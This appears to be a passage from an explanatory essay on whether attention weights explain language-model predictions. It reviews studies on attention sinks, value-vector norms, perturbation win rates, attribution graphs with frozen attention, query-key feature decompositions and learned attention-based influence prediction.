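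Attention weights are harder to separate from the parameters that compute them when a model has many attention layers. If an experimenter overrides the weights in the third layer, the hidden states change from there on, and every later head computes its queries, keys and values from the changed states. Jain and Wallace could keep all the hidden states fixed because only an output layer came after the weighted sum. With a transformer, the experimenter has to decide whether the later heads compute new weights or keep their old ones. New weights may offset the change, while old weights no longer match the hidden states, which is the kind of detachment that Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to.

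Holding attention weights fixed can measurably change the result of an experiment. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from their company, Anthropic. They suppressed a signal that makes certain heads attend to a name earlier in the text. To change the model's prediction, they had to do this in roughly 3–10% of the heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they also kept the attention weights of all the other heads fixed. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a position, a later head starts attending to it instead.

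Some attention heads act as back-ups that take over when another head is changed. A head may therefore have produced the output in the unaltered model even if changing it has no effect on that output.

### Large weights on short vectors

A head's output is Σₜ αₜvₜ, where αₜ is the attention weight on position t and vₜ is the value vector there. If vₜ is close to zero, position t adds almost nothing to the output, even if its weight is large. Kobayashi and colleagues made this point in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). They measured the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone, and found that BERT's special markers, which often receive large weights, contribute little.

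Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.9 to the first token of a text and 0.1 to "superb". If their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5, the first token contributes a vector of length 0.09 and "superb" contributes one of length 0.5. A heatmap of the weights would shade the first token nine times as heavily, although "superb" contributes more than five times as much.

Many language models give a large share of their attention to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are. Researchers call this an attention sink. Dangal and Shakya (2026) encountered it in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* while measuring how attention falls with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the average weight on a token 95 positions back was about 0.0014. At exactly 100 positions, where their sampling could land on the first token of the text, it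 rose to about 0.04. They excluded that distance from the analysis.

One plausible reason for sinks is that softmax weights must sum to 1, even when no token is relevant to the head. Weight on a first token with a short value vector adds little to the head's output, but it limits how much other positions can contribute. If the sink's weight in the example fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the contribution from "superb" would rise from 0.5 to 2.5.

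In the 2019 classifier, a rating of zero has the same effect as an empty value vector, but a reader could at least look up the rating. In a transformer, a value vector's effect on the output also depends on all the later layers.

### Does extra attention change what the model does?

Dangal and Shakya asked whether the fall in attention with distance limits how well models use earlier text. In the three models for which they give full figures, the average weight on a token 80 positions back was 82% to 92% lower than on one five positions back. They hypothesized that articles, prepositions and punctuation relay context forward. If so, extra attention to these tokens should help models use earlier text.

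To test this, they added a bonus δ to the score of every function word before the softmax, in all heads and layers:

αₜ ∝ exp(sₜ + δ) for function words, and αₜ ∝ exp(sₜ) for all other tokens

With the largest bonus, δ = 2, the average attention weight on function words rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). The rise is modest, given that a bonus of 2 multiplies a function word's weight relative to any other token by e², or about 7.4. In heads where function words already receive most of the attention, their share can increase only slightly.

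The expected improvement did not appear. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant gain at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net change of about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but that result comes from only two runs.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute "through what their hidden states compute, not through the attention they receive". This goes too far, because in a transformer the hidden state at one position can affect another position only through attention. A function word that received none would contribute nothing to later predictions. The experiment tests whether *more* attention than the model learned to give would help, so a null result is compatible with the learned amount being necessary, or even about right.

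There are also simpler reasons to be cautious about this experiment. It applied the same bonus to every head, including heads that may have nothing to do with carrying context. It confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but much of the behaviour it tested was at distances of 40 to 90 tokens. The paper also formally defines degradation only for attention weights, so it is somewhat unclear how closely the score in this experiment tracks the models' predictions.

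In another test, the models read four similar facts about people with invented names and had to rank the right name above the other three. As the distance to the fact grew from 10 to 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B's success rate rose from 36% to 84%, and LLaMA-3.2-1B's from 35.5% to 58.5%. Attention falls faster with distance in LLaMA-3.2-1B, so its lower success rate is consistent with the attention curves, although Dangal and Shakya say the curves predict the opposite. Their view is better supported by the fact that both models improved with distance while the average weights shrank. This evidence is also uncertain, because the facts lay further apart at longer distances.

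To save memory, some systems discard tokens that have received little attention so far. If a token's attention weight is a poor guide to its effect, these systems may discard the wrong ones.

### Do the most attended words beat random words?

Another way to test attention in a language model is to leave its weights alone and change the text. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, did this with seven models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the attention weights over all heads and layers and kept the 20% of tokens with the highest averages. They then either deleted the other tokens or replaced them with tokens from other texts, and measured how much of the prediction survived:

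(score with the kept tokens − score with no text) / (score with the full text − score with no text)

In an example from Basu and Chakraborty, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78. The score is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left and 0.50 with no text, so the two words preserve 79% of the signal. Almost any two words might do as well, so they repeated the calculation with 50 random sets of the same size and counted how many preserved less of the signal than the explanation did. The win rate is the percentage of random sets the explanation beats, and 50% is chance level.

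The table gives the win rates for attention as percentages. In each cell, the first figure comes from deleting the other tokens and the second from replacing them. The datasets are SST, IMDb, e-SNLI (the SNLI sentence pairs with human explanations) and AG News.

| Model | SST | IMDb | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
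| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

Attention did worse than chance in 4 of the 28 combinations with deletion and in 7 with replacement. Several of these results are within a point or two of 50%, which is too close to distinguish from chance, since the confidence intervals Basu and Chakraborty report for other results often extend four or five points either side. The most credible failures are GPT-2 on IMDb and LFM2 on SST, which are clearly below 50% with both methods.

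Gradients did worse, and with deletion they were below chance in 14 of the 28 combinations. For four short film reviews full of praise, the gradients in Llama 3.1 singled out words such as "a" and "uses", and the explanation beat none of the random sets.

The deletion and replacement results differ most for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention's win rate is 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement. A researcher who had used only one method would have called the same heatmaps either excellent or worse than random, depending on the method. On IMDb, the win rate is higher with replacement, perhaps because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves a text unlike anything the model normally reads.

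Attention's win rate also varied with the wording of the task, from 43% to 73% across five ways of asking GPT-2 for the sentiment of an SST sentence. Attention's lowest figure under deletion, 15.8% for GPT-2 on French reviews, is hard to rely on because another test in the same paper gives 49.0% for the same model, language and share of tokens.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to detached weights does not apply here, because the model computes its own weights for every text it reads. The results show that averaged attention can identify important words for one model and task but fail for another, with no obvious sign of this in the heatmap. Convincing highlighted words are not a reliable sign of success either, since the win rates on e-SNLI had almost no correlation with how well the words matched those that people had marked. But an average over all heads counts a sink head as much as a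 head that retrieves the answer, so the averaging may be what causes a low win rate.

### Tracing features with attention held fixed

Some researchers deliberately take the attention weights as given. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did so in *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a method developed at Anthropic for drawing attribution graphs. An attribution graph maps the steps by which a model arrives at its next token. The steps consist of features, internal signals that tend to become active for a recognisable concept, such as the name "Sally".

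Each transformer layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for the feed-forward parts, made up of features that are mostly inactive. For a given prompt, they run the original model, record its attention weights and keep them fixed. They can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.

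Fixing the attention weights simplifies this calculation. If each αₜ is constant, the head's output Σₜ αₜvₜ is a weighted sum of the value vectors, and the contributions of different features can be added together. Like Jain and Wallace's gradients, the method measures effects that pass through the value vectors and omits those that pass through the attention weights.

The graph holds the attention weights fixed at the values the model computed for that prompt, so it doesn't depend on weights the model would never produce. But it can't show what a word did by attracting or diverting attention. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model that Ameisen and colleagues studied completes the acronym with "DAG", yet "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that the word mainly affects the attention weights, where their method can't detect its effect.

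Attribution graphs don't show why a model attends to one word rather than another, and for some prompts that is the main thing a reader wants to know. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a direct link from the earlier "Sally" to the output, so a reader learns only that the model wrote "Sally" because the word was already there, not why it attended to that word instead of "visiting" or "sad". Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

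This is the most direct support from current research for Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that attention weights should not be separated from the parameters that compute them. It shows that the graphs answer a narrower question, not that they are wrong.

### Why a head attends where it does

Four months later, Kamath and colleagues added an explanation of the weights. It starts from the score that a head computes before the softmax. If x_q is the hidden state at the attending position and x_k the one at the position it may attend to, then

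s = x_qᵀ W x_k

where W combines the head's query and key matrices. (They leave aside scaling and the way many models encode word order.) The procedure has five steps:

1. Write each hidden state as a sum of features, each with a level of activity, plus a constant and a remainder that the features don't capture.
2. Multiply out the formula. Each feature at the attending position now pairs with each feature at the other position:

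   s = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ) + terms for the constants and remainders

   where aᵢ and bⱼ are the activities and fᵢ and gⱼ the directions of the features. The terms add up exactly to the score.
3. List the pairs by size. The largest show which features drew the head to that position or kept it away.
4. Calculate how much each head contributed to each link in the attribution graph. This is the attention weight multiplied by what the head carries from the earlier feature to the later one, so a large weight on an empty value vector counts for nothing.
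5. Change one of the important features, only where the head uses it to compute its scores, and check whether the attention and the output change as expected.

For "Aunt Sally", the important heads combine two signals, one that marks any name and one that marks the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the second signal at "Sally", only in the calculation of these heads' scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

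They also asked the model what year the Second World War ended and gave it three dates to choose from. The heads that selected the answer attended to the 1945 option because it carried a feature meaning "correct answer". Weakening that feature on the 1945 option and adding it to another could change the model's choice.

In a third case, the model is asked whether a banana is yellow and answers yes. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others do so when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries moved their attention and changed the answer to no. The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. For the banana question, Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear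 evidence of this.

An explanation of this kind includes most of what a heatmap leaves out: the features that led to the score, the parameters that combined them, and how the head used the result. It also passes a counterfactual test in which the experimenter leaves the attention module in place, changes its input, and lets it compute the new weights.

An explanation based on pairs of features still explains the score rather than the weight. Suppose two pairs of features give "Sally" a score of 3 and the only other position has a score of 0. "Sally" then gets a weight of 0.95. If the text also contained another aunt's name with a score of 3, the weight of "Sally" would fall to 0.49, but the explanation of its score would not change. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to find out why a head did *not* attend elsewhere. In the question about the war, the remainder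 terms also hid how the "correct answer" feature arose.

### Successors in 2026

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, account for the competition between positions by analyzing the attention weight itself. They split the inputs to a head into small signals, each from one earlier component in one direction that the head can detect. They then remove the most influential signals one at a time, recalculating the softmax each time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold, and treat the removed signals as the explanation.

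Repeating this for earlier heads gives a circuit for the whole prompt. On the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names, the circuits in Gemma-2 2B had 215 connections on average, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version of the method that used a linear approximation to the softmax. But an automatic test could find a meaningful description for only 31% of the signals in that model, compared with 63% in the much smaller GPT-2.

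In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) choose a property and compare how queries and keys vary together when it matches and when it doesn't. The difference isolates the part of an attention head's calculation that depends on the property. In small trained heads where they knew the right answer, swapping those parts between two positions moved all the attention from one to the other. They also applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. The method can find only properties that researchers think to look for. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has extended attribution graphs with interpretable parts for attention.

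Anthropic's follow-up work, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), examines how a head behaves across many texts. It found that a head's behaviour on a single task is often a poor guide to what it does in general. One head, which earlier work had described as measuring the length of a line, also links the parts of long words and the two parts of a year such as 1776, which the model splits in two. Explanations of individual examples suggested that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested every year, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

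Another example from Luger and colleagues shows that a heatmap of a language model's attention may reveal little about the words themselves. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. It did so because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". The later head seems to respond to a mismatch between countries. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. When they used other African countries instead, the median weight was 0.27.

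A heatmap would have shaded "a", and no reader could have guessed why. Tutek and Šnajder's point about the 2019 classifier, that a weight belongs to a word in context, applies here too. But researchers can now sometimes find out which part of the context the head responded to. Of the four heads Luger and colleagues describe, they consider one only partly understood, and they have no precise description of another to test.

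### Using attention weights to predict influence

All this takes a lot of work for a single prompt. Someone who only wants to know which sentences of a document influenced an answer may not need to know why the model attended to them. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use attention weights as raw material for a prediction. For each part of the text, they add up the attention it received in each head and combine the totals:

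predicted influence = Σ_h θ_h A_h

where A_h is the attention from head h and θ_h is a coefficient that says how far to rely on that head.

The coefficients were learned from 2,000 examples by hiding random parts of each text 32 times and measuring how the probability of the model's original answer changed. This takes about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times, but it has to be done only once per model. For a new text, the calculation takes less than half the time of a single run.

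Tests of the method on summaries, question answering and reasoning measured how far the probability of the answer fell when the five highest-scoring parts were removed, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. The method did better than averaged attention and gradients, and about as well as fitting a separate model to dozens of removals for every text. The contrast was greatest for Phi-3.5-Mini, where averaged attention was very inaccurate. Coefficients from a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as coefficients from the task in question.

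Attention weights in current models carry information about influence, but averaging over heads hides much of it. Per-head coefficients supply some of the information a heatmap omits, because a head whose values rarely affect the output can get a coefficient near zero. But since each coefficient is an average over many texts, it doesn't show when a usually important head has put its weight on a value vector that contributes almost nothing in a particular text.

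Some of the agreement between attention and influence also follows from the design of the test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove part of a text by hiding it from every head in every layer. Hiding a token that no head attends to changes nothing, so very low attention everywhere guarantees low influence. The achievement is identifying which large weights matter.

Like the barometer's reading, a head's attention weights can be a useful predictor without being a causal explanation, because they may only tend to accompany the work of other heads. The removals measure the causal effect, and the attention weights provide an estimate of it with less computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images. Its predictor takes each head's average attention from a passage of reasoning to a region of the image, which gives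 1,152 numbers in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads.

When a model writes out its reasoning, part of the prompt may influence the answer only through an intermediate step. Suppose 70% of the influence on an answer comes from a reasoning step and 30% comes directly from sentence A, and the reasoning step depends entirely on sentence B. A method that counts only direct influence from the prompt gives A all the credit. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces influence back through earlier steps, using graphs different from Anthropic's, and would give B 70% of the credit. This improved the accuracy of several attribution methods, by up to 40% on average. The method sets negative influences to zero to keep the sums stable, so the explanation omits any sentence that counted against the answer.

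### Why not use a method made for the purpose?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) question why researchers should defend attention as an explanation at all. They observe that most researchers in the debate want to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most for a prediction, which is what saliency methods are designed to do. Some of these methods use gradients, some pass the output's score back through the layers to the words, and some remove words and measure the effect. Most of them cover the whole path from the words to the output, whereas attention weights describe only one point along it. Researchers who judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients might as well use the gradients.

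Bastings and Filippova's argument about the goal has held up well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set their standard for influence by removing parts of the text and measuring the result, which is one of the saliency methods that Bastings and Filippova describe. They use attention weights only to help approximate that measurement.

Their case for ignoring attention in practice now looks weaker. They argued that attention's need for little computation was no reason to prefer it, since a gradient needs only one forward and one backward run of the model. For a large model and a long text, those runs take substantial computation, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues got better results in an eighth of the time that the backward run alone takes. In Basu and Chakraborty's deletion tests, gradients also fell below chance far more often than attention did.

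These comparisons are not entirely fair to Bastings and Filippova, who distinguish sensitivity from saliency. The size of a gradient, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, measures only sensitivity. To estimate saliency, or how much a word contributed, one has to multiply the gradient by the word's vector. But the more elaborate methods aren't reliably better. When Basu and Chakraborty tested BERT on IMDb, plain gradients did significantly better than random words for 57% of reviews, and attention did for 33%. Integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, did not do significantly better for any.

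Bastings and Filippova also concede that a list of word scores is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense", and that studying the role of attention is a legitimate aim in itself. For example, a good saliency method might well mark "Sally" and the earlier "Aunt" as important in the "Aunt Sally" prompt, but one has to examine how certain heads compute their attention weights to learn that they were selecting for the name of an aunt or uncle.
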